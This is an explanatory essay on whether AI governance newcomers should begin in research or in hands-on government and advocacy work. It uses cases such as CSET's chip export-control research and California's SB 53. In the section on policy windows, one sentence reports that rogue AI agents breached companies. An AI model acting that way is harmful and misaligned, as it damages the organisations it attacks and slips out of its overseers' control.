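# Research training or hands-on policy work: how newcomers to AI governance should start

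## What AI governance newcomers do in research jobs and in government jobs

AI governance is the set of rules, institutions and decisions through which governments and companies steer how artificial intelligence is developed and used, and the study of these. The field is young, and people enter it from law, economics, computer science, philosophy and other backgrounds. Newcomers can start in two broad ways. In research training, they learn to choose questions, gather evidence and write analysis under supervision, at a university, on a research fellowship or at a think tank (an organisation outside government that researches policy and tries to inform or influence policymakers). In a policy apprenticeship, they learn by doing junior work beside experienced people in a legislature, an agency, a campaign or an advocacy group. People in the field disagree about which should come first, and the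 disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what the jobs involve.

Miles Brundage (2024), whose advice to newcomers draws on time at OpenAI, the US Department of Energy and two universities, divides the work into research, implementation and engagement. A researcher might study the design of international institutions for AI. Implementation means turning a policy idea into a working law, rule or programme. Engagement means dealing with the people who have a stake in a decision, and it includes advocacy, which means trying to persuade officials or the public to adopt a policy. Many jobs mix these. Brundage gives the example of a "trust and safety" team at an AI company, which does a lot of implementation and some research and engagement.

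### One proposal, from idea to enforcement

henryj (2025), in *Don't Say "I Want to Work In AI Policy"*, describes policy as a pipeline: some people have ideas, others put them into policy language, others lobby for them, legislators and rulemakers adopt them, and then someone has to enforce the result. (The real process loops back on itself a good deal, as the post concedes.)

One example is the idea that developers of frontier models, the most powerful AI models, should disclose how they manage risks and that the state should be able to check. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) traces this idea to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, written by academics and other experts. Legislative staff then had to turn the idea into statutory text, which meant deciding what counts as an incident and which developers are large enough to be covered. State Senator Scott Wiener carried the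 bill, SB 53, while advocacy groups and companies lobbied over its contents. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025.

More than a year after the signature, Ziosi and colleagues were still working out which companies the policy should cover, how detailed a company's published safety framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports. The incident reports go to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Michael Chen, one of the report's writers, did his share of the writing at Oxford and now works at that office. The state's attorney general can seek penalties, and Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, thinks newcomers from the AI world badly misjudge this enforcement stage. In an interview in the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Launchpad* (2026), he recalls their surprise at the suggestion that an attorney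 general might read a definition differently from the people who drafted it.

New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier AI laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. Federal policy is less clear. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) describes an executive order that gave national security agencies early access to new models only if companies agreed, and no power to block a launch. By October, Conner (2026) was calling the administration's newer framework a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, but noted that officials had not released it and that outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

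### The working week in five places

A junior researcher at a think tank mostly reads and drafts. *Working In*, a careers guide from Leadership for Educational Equity, lists monitoring legislation, drafting reports, writing op-eds and convening stakeholders. Much of this work supports somebody else. For example, the American Enterprise Institute's 2025 job advertisement *Research Assistant, Technology Policy* is for a post assisting the institute's technology scholars. Research assistants at universities tend to do more statistics. They often work on academic papers, using programs such as Stata and R, and may also design questionnaires or write grant applications, according to the guide *What do RAs do?* In an AI group, they might study what tests a developer should have to run before releasing a model.

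Newcomers in research usually get a supervisor's comments on a draft within days or weeks, so they learn fairly soon whether the argument holds together. It takes them much longer to find out whether anyone could use the work, if they ever do. Before he managed people, Brundage typically spent some months on a project, occasionally weeks or years. *AI policy and strategy research*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, warns that even after a policy passes, it is hard to know whether a particular piece of research made a difference.

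In a legislator's personal office, a newcomer's main work is often answering mail. The Congressional Research Service (2025), which does research for Congress, analysed 1,377 job advertisements from members' personal offices. Entry-level legislative staff are usually legislative correspondents, who draft replies to constituents, do the research behind them and track bills. At the next level, legislative assistants handle between one and nine issues and draft bills, amendments, memos and floor statements. Offices typically asked applicants for this job to have no more than two years' experience on Capitol Hill. Advertisements describe what members hope for, and the Service could not tell whether its sample was representative, but they suggest that newcomers can move from answering letters to drafting bills fairly quickly.

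Newcomers with technical expertise may not have to handle the mail. *A Day in the Life of a TechCongress Fellow* describes Anna Nickelson's year working on Commerce Committee business in Senator Ben Ray Luján's office. For each hearing the senator planned to attend, she and her colleagues spent two to five days on a briefing memo. They researched the topic and the witnesses, met interest groups, reviewed the senator's record, and condensed it all into a few pages. Then they wrote questions that a witness could answer within the senator's five minutes. Nickelson often had to change her plans because of the news, and after a flood in New Mexico she was rewriting hearing questions while brushing her teeth. She left slower projects for when Congress was in recess.

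Corrections in such an office come through a short chain of command, from the legislative director, the chief of staff or the member, and they come quickly because the work must be ready for a hearing. Their form depends on the boss. In *Day in the Life of a TechCongress Fellow*, Joel Burke describes some members who have fixed procedures and others who text their staff for an opinion. Both writers were technologists on a selective fellowship, so their accounts are better evidence of what an expert can do in Congress than of what a 22-year-old legislative correspondent does.

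Committees decide whether bills move forward, and their staff work for more members than staff in a personal office, who work for one. Committee staff answer to the chair or to the ranking member (the senior member of the minority party), but they nominally work for all of that party's members on the committee, according to AAFP's *Capitol Hill staff 101*, a training page from an association of family doctors. Nickelson worked with the subcommittee's staff to brief the other minority offices, choose the minority's witness and prepare that witness to testify. A newcomer on a committee probably drafts background sections for the same memos and has them corrected by a specialist, since some committee staff, by Burke's account, have been there for a decade or longer. Many of these newcomers are likely to be fellows, who according to the Gerontological Society of America may spend six months to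 a year on a committee's general issues or on particular bills. How often their work is corrected depends on the committee's schedule. Halfway through Nickelson's year, the Senate Commerce Committee had reached its twelfth markup, a session for amending bills, while another fellow's committee was about to hold its first.

Executive agencies carry out laws and presidential orders, and their work varies so much that there is hardly a typical week. 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* mentions staff who design research programmes, run laboratory experiments or manage defence contracts. The offices that work on AI include the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of advanced chips, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates models. A newcomer might draft a test procedure at the Center or a paragraph of licensing guidance at the Bureau.

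Papers that reach senior officials are short, whatever the subject. Todd Moss, a former deputy assistant secretary of state, says in the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *How to shape policy from outside government* that in government he saw a steady stream of summaries, usually of a page or less, and never a regression table. He also says the hard part was getting different offices of the same government to agree. This suggests that a junior official's draft goes through two rounds of correction, one from a supervisor, perhaps the same afternoon, and another from every office with a reason to object, which could take months. Moss describes these papers as a reader, and a junior official who drafts them may find the process messier.

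Advocacy groups share some of the think tanks' methods but lobby more. Their staff write proposals, meet officials to press a position, or get constituents to phone their senators. In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation published a framework that would make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A junior employee would more likely write the one-page handout or the script for the phone calls. A campaign director corrects the draft first, and the employee learns more if a congressional aide loses interest during a meeting. This feedback is fast, but it is about whether the message persuades, and the meeting may never reveal whether the policy would work. Election campaigns are the extreme case, because the result comes on a known date and seldom has much to do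 with AI. Congressional offices do value campaign experience. In the Congressional Research Service's sample, advertisements for communications assistants listed it alongside work in Congress.

### Civil servants, appointees and fellows

Agencies and the White House employ both civil servants and political appointees. Civil servants generally get their jobs through public openings and stay when the presidency changes hands. An engineer who tests models at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would normally be a civil servant. Political appointees, such as the Secretary of Commerce, advance one president's priorities and usually leave with that president. 80,000 Hours counts roughly 4,000 such positions. They are rarely a first job, though a junior think tank researcher sometimes follows a boss into a new administration. The distinction may be weakening, since some analysts argue that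 recent Trump administration policies bring political vetting into civil service hiring. Congressional staff belong to neither group. They nearly always work for one party, and their jobs depend on whether the member wins reelection.

Federal agencies hire slowly, and a fellowship can spare a person much of the wait. The word "fellowship" also covers a quite different arrangement, in which a newcomer does a supervised research project for a fixed term. GovAI, a research organisation that began at Oxford, and MATS, a mentoring programme better known for technical AI safety, both run research fellowships of this kind. Many other research fellowships are not meant for beginners. For example, the Wilson Center (2026) said it was recruiting world-class scholars when it opened its 2027–2028 competition.

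A placement fellowship puts a newcomer to work in a host office for a fixed term, usually in government and sometimes in a think tank. TechCongress, where Nickelson and Burke were fellows, places technologists with a member of Congress or a committee for a year, according to Tech Jobs for Good's *TechCongress*. The American Association for the Advancement of Science runs a much older program for scientists. According to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), the Horizon Fellowship trains people part-time and remotely for about three months, helps them find a host, and then pays them while the host directs all their work. Fellows and senior fellows stay for twelve months and may renew. Junior fellows typically have less than three years of full-time work and no doctorate. They stay for six months on a base salary of $78,000 and can go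 only to think tanks.

Horizon picks its fellows partly through interviews and a paid work test, so any later success may partly reflect who got in rather than what the programme did. It also matters who recommends these routes. 80,000 Hours suggests Horizon and TechCongress to its readers and lists GovAI among its top research organisations. The same list includes Coefficient Giving, which 80,000 Hours discloses as its main funder.

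### Which should come first

People who argue for government experience often appeal to tacit knowledge, which is know-how gained by practice that cannot be fully written down. Moss can explain in an interview that participants settle the outcome of an interagency meeting before it begins, but he cannot pass on the skill of working out what twenty strangers around the table want and what their bosses have told them to block.

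Both camps appeal to career capital, meaning the skills, knowledge, contacts and credentials that help a person get and do later jobs. Its value varies between employers. According to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a strong letter to a constituent helps an application to a congressional office more than a ten-page research paper does. Think tanks, by contrast, often expect a policy brief or a blog post.

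Brundage thinks many AI policy papers miss policy windows, the short periods in which a policy change becomes possible, because the papers are either too early and too abstract to act on, or specific but late. The attacks of September 11, 2001 opened such a window, and Congress passed the PATRIOT Act a month and a half later. AI may have had a smaller one this summer. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House completed its testing framework weeks after rogue AI agents breached companies, although the June executive order shows that officials were already interested.

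Which setting should come first, and for how long, may depend on the person. An engineer with ten years in industry and an undergraduate with none could reasonably choose differently, as could a foreign national, who cannot hold the US security clearance that many executive branch jobs require. The options also vary in length. A junior Horizon placement lasts six months, a strong performer in Congress might go from intern to an influential role in two or three years, and a doctorate can take six or more. A long stay anywhere may also lead to value drift, a gradual change in a person's aims under the influence of the people and institutions they work with.

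Research jobs and government jobs overlap more than their names suggest. Nickelson's hearing memos were research done quickly for one reader. Some think tanks also teach hands-on policy work. Most of Moss's policy work at his own organisation, the Energy for Growth Hub, consists of one- and two-page memos that he writes for a particular official and never publishes. He tries ideas out on insiders long before the public sees them. When he and a colleague at an earlier think tank first pitched a new federal development finance agency to Senator Bob Corker, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, Corker stood up and told them it was a terrible idea. By the third conversation, Corker's aide was bringing them improvements. A research assistant who had prepared the papers for those meetings and sat in on them would have been getting training in both research and policy work.

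## The case for learning research first

People in high office have little time to learn, so they work mostly from what they knew when they arrived. Henry Kissinger, who taught at Harvard before becoming Richard Nixon's national security adviser in 1969, made this argument in his memoir *White House Years* (1979). High office, he wrote, "teaches decision-making, not substance" and "consumes intellectual capital; it does not create it." He qualified this with "on the whole," a phrase that is missing from the extracts in TIME's *Crisis and Confrontation* but appears in the fuller passage quoted in ArtsJournal's *Henry Kissinger on the illusion of growing into an office* (2015). In a related remark, which the quotations site WIST (2015) places in the book's third chapter, Kissinger says leaders use up the convictions they formed before taking office because urgent business leaves them little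 time to reflect.

If Kissinger is right, newcomers should study a subject before taking a job that depends on knowing it. But he had cabinet members in mind, and as a former professor he had a reason to value academic expertise in government. A junior official who licenses chip exports may learn a great deal about chips on the job. Still, junior staff are short of time too. Anna Nickelson's hearing memos in the Senate took two to five days each, which is enough time to summarise what others have found but not to discover much that is new.

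What people learn about AI may also go out of date before they can use it. Facts about particular models are outdated within months, but some explanations last longer. Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown professor, wrote a paper on machine learning for policymakers before he joined the Biden White House. In a transcript from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, an event host says the paper still held up surprisingly well (CSIS 2024). Hosts tend to praise their guests, but the example suggests that newcomers should spend their study time on how the technology works and what it depends on.

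Mistakes also do less harm in research. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, it is much harder to reverse a harmful policy than to correct a misguided think tank report. The guide cites the major opioid legislation Congress passed in 2016 and 2018 as an example of well-meant laws that fell short. The laws were aimed mainly at prescriptions, and deaths kept rising through 2022, partly because illegally made fentanyl was driving the increase. A supervisor could catch the same misdiagnosis in a research assistant's draft before it affected anyone, so on this view, people should train their judgment in research first.

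This matters less for beginners than for senior people, because supervisors and other offices check a junior official's drafts. Some policies are also easier to undo than the argument assumes. The Biden administration issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which limited chip exports around the world, in January 2025, and by July the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) was describing it as rescinded. Research errors do little harm mainly while nobody in power relies on the research. Once officials rely on it, they can write a paper's mistakes into a rule. People who recommend research first can therefore claim both that its errors are harmless and that its influence is large only if they mean that newcomers make the errors early and have the influence later.

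Research also gives newcomers work to show employers. Brundage calls written output the "currency" of careers in AI policy, because employers can't learn enough from degrees and job titles. A published paper lets a stranger see how its writer reasons. Government work is harder to publish, partly because readers may take it for the official position, so someone could draft good memos for two years and have few to show the next employer. For newcomers without a big new idea, Brundage suggests reviewing a book, summarising a conference or commenting on a recent paper, and he notes that short, informal pieces bring feedback sooner. He has mostly worked in research and hired researchers, so he may overrate writing as a credential for other jobs. Congressional offices, for instance, would often rather see a good letter to a constituent.

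Expertise can also let a person enter government at a more senior level. 80,000 Hours says that master's degrees in policy, law degrees and relevant doctorates are often required or strongly preferred for senior posts. It generally advises against taking a low-level civil service job as a first step towards influencing AI policy, because promotion to a senior post usually takes a long time. But it also lists earlier government or political experience as useful preparation, and a doctorate can easily take longer than working up from a junior post in Congress. This argument is strongest for people who want the degree anyway, or who can get a research job without one.

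Research jobs are also open to more people. Most federal jobs require US citizenship, and green card holders can get some jobs in Congress, though with more difficulty. Many think tanks hire non-citizens. Party history can also limit government work. A history with one party, including donations to it, can tie a person to that party for many government jobs and rule out political appointments while the other party holds the White House. A newcomer can put off choosing a party by working at a nonpartisan think tank, though some think tanks are openly aligned with one. Access to jobs may be reason enough for a foreign national in Washington to start in research, but it matters little for a citizen who already knows which party to work for.

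### What research training consists of

A new researcher first has to learn how to choose a question. 80,000 Hours says the question should matter and be one the researcher can make progress on, and newcomers tend to forget the second requirement. "How can the United States stay ahead in AI chips?" matters, but it is too broad to work on. Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, broke it down by asking what China would need to make leading chips itself. One key constraint was photolithography equipment, the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon. Only companies in the Netherlands and Japan sold the essential machines, which narrowed the question to what a few firms could sell, and to whom.

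The next step is to test the claim, mostly by looking for ways it could be wrong. For example, Chinese firms might be able to build the machines themselves, or keep old ones running without foreign parts. Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, concluded that without access to foreign equipment, China could hardly build advanced chip factories, or keep them running, for the foreseeable future. That is a strong prediction, and a good supervisor would ask how long "foreseeable" is.

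Then the researcher compares options. Governments could stop selling China the finished chips, stop selling it the machines that make them, or do some of each. Khan and Flynn favoured blocking the machines, so that China would have to keep buying its best chips from democracies, which could then refuse sales to particular users or for particular purposes. Each option has drawbacks. Blocking the machines means toolmakers lose Chinese customers, though CSET's *Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints* argues that their revenue should recover as the United States and its allies build new factories.

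A paper for a decision maker also has to say who should do what. The recommendations on that page are two sentences long and specific enough for an official to take to a meeting. They call for the United States to work with the Netherlands and Japan to bar exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China, and with South Korea and Taiwan on targeted controls on the chips.

The last part is revising after criticism. 80,000 Hours advises researchers to seek comments, especially from people who disagree with them. It suggests that newcomers test themselves by writing a few analyses and asking for reactions. If a month or so of this brings no encouragement and little progress, it advises against spending more time working alone, since many researchers do their best work only with mentors and colleagues.

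For example, nobody can answer the question "Should AI models be licensed?" as it stands. A licence might be permission to train a model, to release it, or to sell it to hospitals, and it's unclear what harm the licence is meant to prevent. A researcher might pick one harm, such as models helping criminals break into computer systems, and one kind of licence, such as a federal power to block a model's release until it passes a hacking test. The researcher also needs an alternative to compare it with. An obvious one is California's SB 53, which requires published safety frameworks and incident reports. The question could then become: "Which recent AI-assisted break-ins would a federal test before release have prevented that California's rules would not have, and could the Center for AI Standards and Innovation run the test within 30 days?"

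A junior researcher could make progress on that in a couple of months. She could collect publicly reported break-ins and check whether a test would have revealed the model's ability in each case. People who have run such tests could tell her how long they take and how many staff they need. She could then compare the licence with some weaker options, such as voluntary testing, or compulsory testing without the power to block a release. Finally, she could write two pages for a committee's staff, with the recommendation at the top.

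A reviewer might point out that a company can use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it, so a licence for release would come too late to prevent some harms. The researcher would then have to check how many of her cases were like that. Her answer still wouldn't settle whether a licence should be required, because that also depends on how much delay is worth accepting to prevent a given number of break-ins. This is a judgment about values, and the memo ought to leave it to whoever has to answer to voters.

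### The Center for Security and Emerging Technology

80,000 Hours opens its guide to policy research with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown University think tank where Khan and Flynn worked on chips. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) records a founding grant of $55 million over five years. Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence, Policy Comes to Georgetown* called it the country's largest centre on AI and policy. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community.

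One of CSET's stated goals was to prepare staff and students for key policy jobs, so their later moves into government were intended. Open Philanthropy also acknowledged risks in the grant, including that it might be too early for anyone to give useful advice about advanced AI and that CSET might prompt premature regulation by drawing attention to the subject. Two further grants in 2021 brought the foundation's total to almost $102 million, and by July 2022 CSET had more than 50 full-time staff, according to EA Forum's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*.

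When CSET began, few policymakers were thinking about AI. Khan's brief on chips came out in December 2019. Flynn's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) followed in February, and a joint paper by Flynn and Khan in April. According to CSET's summary of a paper by Buchanan, who directed its work on AI and cybersecurity, he explained to policymakers in one sentence that machine learning systems use computing power to run algorithms that learn from data. Of the three, computing power is the one that comes as physical hardware, which helps explain the interest in chips. CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* then combined "protect" and "promote" measures to keep China dependent on the United States and its allies for advanced chips.

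CSET's researchers also took their findings to officials. Khan testified on semiconductors and AI before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and CSET held an event with the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created and whose members included Matheny. CSET reported that Emily Weinstein, another research fellow, proposed a new export control regime to a congressional commission on China in 2022.

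By then several colleagues had gone into government. Matheny took senior technology posts in the Biden White House in 2021, and Tarun Chhabra, a former senior fellow, became senior director for technology and national security there, according to CSET. Matheny brought in Buchanan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow experts from universities and think tanks. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan and the government reimbursed it every month. Buchanan stayed all four years and became the White House special adviser for AI, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ben Buchanan*. Khan worked on chips and AI at the National Security Council and later advised the secretary of commerce, according to the Institute for Progress's *Saif Khan*.

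On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department announced broad new limits on China's ability to buy and make high-end chips (*The United States Announces Export Controls*). The Washington Examiner reports that the news outlet Semafor named Buchanan as one of the key architects of the restrictions. The government did not follow CSET's advice exactly. Khan and Flynn had wanted the United States to act together with the Netherlands and Japan, but it went first, and those two countries adopted their own equipment controls in 2023.

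This is a good example of what Kissinger meant by intellectual capital. People at CSET worked out how the chip industry fitted together while the subject was getting little attention, and some of them held the right jobs when the government wanted to act. They would have had trouble doing that research while working at the White House.

But 80,000 Hours chose CSET because it succeeded, and the two organisations have had the same main funder (Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025). People rarely write up the think tanks whose work went unused, so one success is weak evidence of the next newcomer's odds. It is also hard to know what would have happened without CSET. *Export Controls in the Age of AI* (Leung, Fischer and Dafoe, 2019) took up the subject some months before Khan's first brief, and CSIS's *AI Export Controls for National Security* also argued for controlling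 chipmaking equipment. Biden's advisers might have wanted the controls anyway and hired people who already agreed. CSET's main contribution may have been working out the details and supplying people who knew them.

Most of those people were not beginners, either. Matheny had run an intelligence research agency. Chhabra had already worked at the National Security Council and written speeches for the secretary of defense, according to Indiaspora's *Tarun Chhabra*. Buchanan had a doctorate, a professorship and a book. Khan's move from a research fellowship to the National Security Council comes closest to the path newcomers are told about, but he is a single example, and his think tank was unusually rich and had a very well-connected director.

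CSET's ties to government also drew criticism. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz complained that AI fellows on loan to agencies might be shaping policy for their organisations' funders, and named Dustin Moskovitz, the main source of Open Philanthropy's money and an early investor in the AI company Anthropic. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed all the legal and ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The newspaper acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them. Chhabra later became Anthropic's head of national security policy, according to ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. CSET called its work nonpartisan, but a Republican senator still saw fellows on loan from organisations like it as a way for AI companies to influence a Democratic administration, so a newcomer who chooses a think tank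 to avoid a party label may not avoid one.

Whether the controls were good policy is a separate question. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) compares them with CoCom, the Cold War system for keeping Western technology from the Soviet bloc. CoCom's growth over time weakened enforcement, and it did not keep key technologies from the Soviet Union. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* also discusses enforcement gaps in the US controls of 2022 to 2024. Khan's technical point, however, has held up well. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, reports that China still depends on foreign firms for advanced lithography machines. Huawei will reportedly make 750,000 of its newest AI chips this year, equal to less than 1 percent of the computing capacity produced by its US competitors.

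Bresnick, himself a CSET fellow, wants stricter controls but calls them a delaying tactic and says smuggling is widespread. Meanwhile, the Trump administration has loosened the controls. So the researchers seem to have been right about the machines, but seven years after the first brief, people still disagree about whether the policy works.

### Choosing useful questions without government experience

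Many practitioners would object that a newcomer who has never worked in government can't tell which questions are useful. A 24-year-old might spend six months on the ideal design of a licensing agency when Congress is only debating a definition in section 3 of a bill. People who favour research first concede much of this. 80,000 Hours says that time in policy work helps people see what might be useful to do next, and reports that several experts warn a lot of AI governance research may prove useless. Brundage thinks governments know more than outsiders about which policies are feasible and likely.

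The usual reply is that newcomers can get this knowledge from a supervisor. CSET's founding team, for example, included William Hannas, who had been the main analyst of Chinese science and technology at the CIA's open-source branch, and Michael Sulmeyer, who had directed plans and operations for cyber policy in the office of the secretary of defense. A research assistant with a half-formed question could easily have asked either of them whether anyone in government needed the answer or already had it.

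It takes years to learn how to get a policy through an agency, but a former official can often tell in ten minutes that a research question is useless, which seems enough to save a newcomer from spending six months on it. That only works if the supervisor has been in government fairly recently. Someone who left in 2017 may remember how the Commerce Department makes decisions but not know which office now handles AI. Many supervisors on research fellowships are academics who have never worked in government, and a person writing a blog alone has no supervisor.

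Newcomers may also get good questions from a supervisor for two years and never learn to find their own. A better arrangement is for the newcomer to propose several questions, each with the office that could act on the answer, and for the supervisor to explain which to drop and why. Someone comparing two research jobs could ask each prospective supervisor who in government last used their work, and what for.

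## The case for starting inside government

A good research supervisor can tell a newcomer which office might use a paper, but the paper changes nothing until somebody in that office acts on it, for example by turning the idea into a bill or a rule that a regulator can enforce. In a poll cited by 80,000 Hours, 65 percent of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. But a rule only works if someone settles the details, gets several agencies to agree and drafts language that holds up. 80,000 Hours thinks this implementation work is often a bigger bottleneck than good ideas.

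The European Union's AI Act, for example, describes the duties of developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, only briefly and leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. The code was due by May 2, 2025, but the European Commission published it on July 10, about three weeks before the duties took effect. Hundreds of companies, academics and campaigners took part in the consultation, so there was no shortage of ideas. The slow part seems to have been turning their comments into something that developers would sign and officials could check. However, independent experts chaired the drafting groups, so people outside government did a lot of this work too.

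80,000 Hours bases the bottleneck claim on judgment rather than measurement. Another capable official could help a policy that has stalled because nobody has worked out how to run it, but not one that has stalled for lack of votes. Even if the claim is right, it only shows that good people should work in government at some point, which could be after four years at a think tank. The case for starting in government also depends on junior people there learning things early on that a research job can't teach them.

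### What junior staff get to see

Working in government can teach a newcomer who really decides. 80,000 Hours' *Congressional staffing* quotes Senator Ted Kennedy as saying that staff do 95 percent of the detailed work of drafting and negotiating bills. The guide also draws on a 2015 dissertation by Sara Hagedorn, who found that even the most junior staff develop ideas and present them to the member of Congress. Kennedy's figure is probably rhetorical, but a researcher who addresses a paper to a senator may still have picked the wrong reader. The right one could be a committee aide few outsiders have heard of, and a junior staffer can identify that aide by noticing whose objections stop proposals.

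Junior staff also learn when a proposal is too late. Stand-alone bills rarely pass, so most policy changes have to go into a bill that Congress must pass, such as the annual defence authorisation. Once the committee has settled that bill's text, an improved version of an idea may have to wait a year. Hearing dates are public, but the deadline that matters may be set informally, when the chair's staff mention that they won't reopen a section.

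Negotiations are harder still to follow from outside. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year ban on certain state AI laws. Senators then proposed a narrower version, which made about $500 million in broadband funds conditional on states agreeing not to pass new AI rules. The Senate eventually voted 99 to 1 to remove the whole provision, as 80,000 Hours recounts. The public voting record doesn't show why anyone thought broadband money would win over the doubters, or when the compromise failed. A staff assistant answering phones in a Senate office that June would at least have known what constituents were saying, and might have heard colleagues change their advice from one day to the next.

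In Brussels, staff negotiate laws using a four-column table. Three columns hold the positions of the Commission, the Parliament and the Council of member governments, and the fourth holds the compromise. Laura Caroli handled much of the technical negotiation on the AI Act for Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, and later joined CSIS, a Washington think tank. She had already worked in the Parliament for years, so newcomers should not expect to start in her job. But a trainee in such an office can see how the compromise text develops and ask why a phrase that looked harmless took a week to negotiate.

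Learning about trust takes longer. Politicians can't master every subject they vote on, so they rely on people they trust. Jeanne Roslanowick, a former staff director of the House Financial Services Committee, says that good staff know or learn whom to trust and how to tell talking points from real issues. Julie Chon's career shows how someone comes to be trusted. Chon worked in finance for six years, volunteered for John Kerry's 2004 presidential campaign, took two Democratic Party jobs connected to the Senate and then joined the staff of the Senate Banking Committee. After the 2008 financial crisis, the staff director gave her more and more responsibility. She chose two experts to brief senators and staff, and their presentations helped make the case for strong regulation of derivatives, which became an important part of the Dodd-Frank Act.

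People who favour research first could fairly cite Chon as an example too, since she understood finance before anyone in the Senate trusted her. Studies of lobbyists also suggest that part of what former staff take with them is useful contacts rather than skill.

### Why watching might teach what reading can't

The philosophical argument comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell." A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to say how, and may even have a wrong theory about it. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) explains that people rely on many small cues while attending to the whole, and that attending to the cues themselves spoils the performance. His medical example is closer to office work. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but a student can't use the list without learning to apply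 it at the bedside, and has to work out the last part alone however good the teacher's instructions are.

A new congressional staffer has much the same problem as the medical student. She can read that a bill needs the support of the ranking member's staff. But when an aide from that office says in a meeting that they are "still looking at it," her boss is the one who knows at once that the answer is no. Asked how, the boss might mention the aide's tone, or that he took no notes, but neither sign would be reliable the next time. The staffer learns by sitting through many such meetings and finding out later which polite answers were refusals.

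People who recommend starting in government can overstate how much of what insiders know is tacit. Insiders could easily tell an outsider much of it, such as which aide handles chips or when a committee will close its text, but they haven't written it down or aren't free to publish it. Some of it can even be taught in a classroom. The first two weeks of TechCongress's 2026 fellowship included a session on the parts of a congressional memo and a talk by former fellows on how oversight hearings work. Only what insiders can't put into words, such as how to recognise a polite refusal, is tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense.

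Learning this way can also pass on a mentor's faults. In a passage reproduced in Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*, Polanyi says apprentices can pick up rules the master doesn't consciously know, but only by imitating the master uncritically to that extent. A staffer who imitates a careful legislative director this way acquires good judgment, but if the director is cynical, the staffer may pick up the cynicism too and find it just as hard to notice.

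In *Situated Learning*, Lave and Wenger (1991) examined how newcomers join a group of people who already do the work. In what they call "legitimate peripheral participation," the newcomer does a small but real part of the job and gradually takes on the rest. One of their cases is an apprenticeship among Vai and Gola tailors in West Africa, which lasted about five years. Apprentices learned the steps of making a garment in reverse, starting with sewing on buttons and hemming cuffs, then sewing the pieces together, and later cutting the cloth. This let them see how a finished garment was put together before they had to make one, and kept their early mistakes small.

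Congressional offices follow a similar order, though probably not by design. A legislative correspondent starts by writing letters that explain positions the member has already taken. Later she writes memos on positions the member hasn't yet taken, and after that she works on bills. By explaining two hundred votes to angry constituents, she will learn a good deal about what her boss would support, even if the letters can seem like a waste of a degree to a graduate who came to Washington to work on AI.

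Lave and Wenger also describe an apprenticeship that failed. Managers of supermarket meat departments put apprentice butchers wherever they were most useful, usually at the wrapping machine, and some stayed there for years. In some shops the apprentices couldn't even see the skilled men cutting. One admitted being scared to go into the back room.

Congressional interns can be kept away from substantive work, just as the apprentice butchers were kept at the wrapping machines. Some offices give interns only administrative tasks or seat them in a separate room, according to *Congressional internships*, a guide by an undergraduate who was applying for these posts, with comments from people who had worked in Congress. Apprentice butchers in poor neighbourhoods got more practice at cutting because mistakes there cost the shop less. Similarly, a newcomer may get more real work from a junior House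 member than from a prestigious Senate office. The guide says House interns tend to do a larger share of substantive work, but that could equally be because House offices are smaller.

None of this proves that simply being in an office makes people good at policy. New Learning Online's *Lave and Wenger on Situated Learning* quotes the two writers describing their idea as a way of understanding learning, not a teaching technique.

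In *Cognitive Apprenticeship*, Collins, Brown and Newman (1986) proposed that schools teach reading, writing and mathematics the way a tailor's shop teaches its apprentices. First the learner watches the expert do the task (modelling). Then the learner tries it with hints and reminders from the expert (coaching), who gradually helps less (fading). Unlike sewing, thinking can't be watched, so experts have to do some of it aloud. A student who reads a good essay, for example, can't see the openings its writer discarded.

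In a Senate office, a legislative assistant might prepare a hearing memo with a newcomer beside her, explaining why she is leaving out a witness's favourite statistic. The newcomer drafts the next memo, modelled on the first, and the assistant goes through it page by page. By the sixth memo, the assistant reads only the final version. Collins and colleagues also want learners to compare their own attempts with an expert's, so the newcomer could write her questions for the witness before seeing the assistant's.

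Newcomers learn from the work only if the office lets them into some of the meetings where people make decisions, and somebody explains afterwards why a meeting went as it did. Their drafts should come back with reasons for the changes, because they learn little when a boss silently rewrites a memo, even if the memo improves. Their tasks should also get harder over time. All of this costs little money, but it takes up the time of the busiest people in the office.

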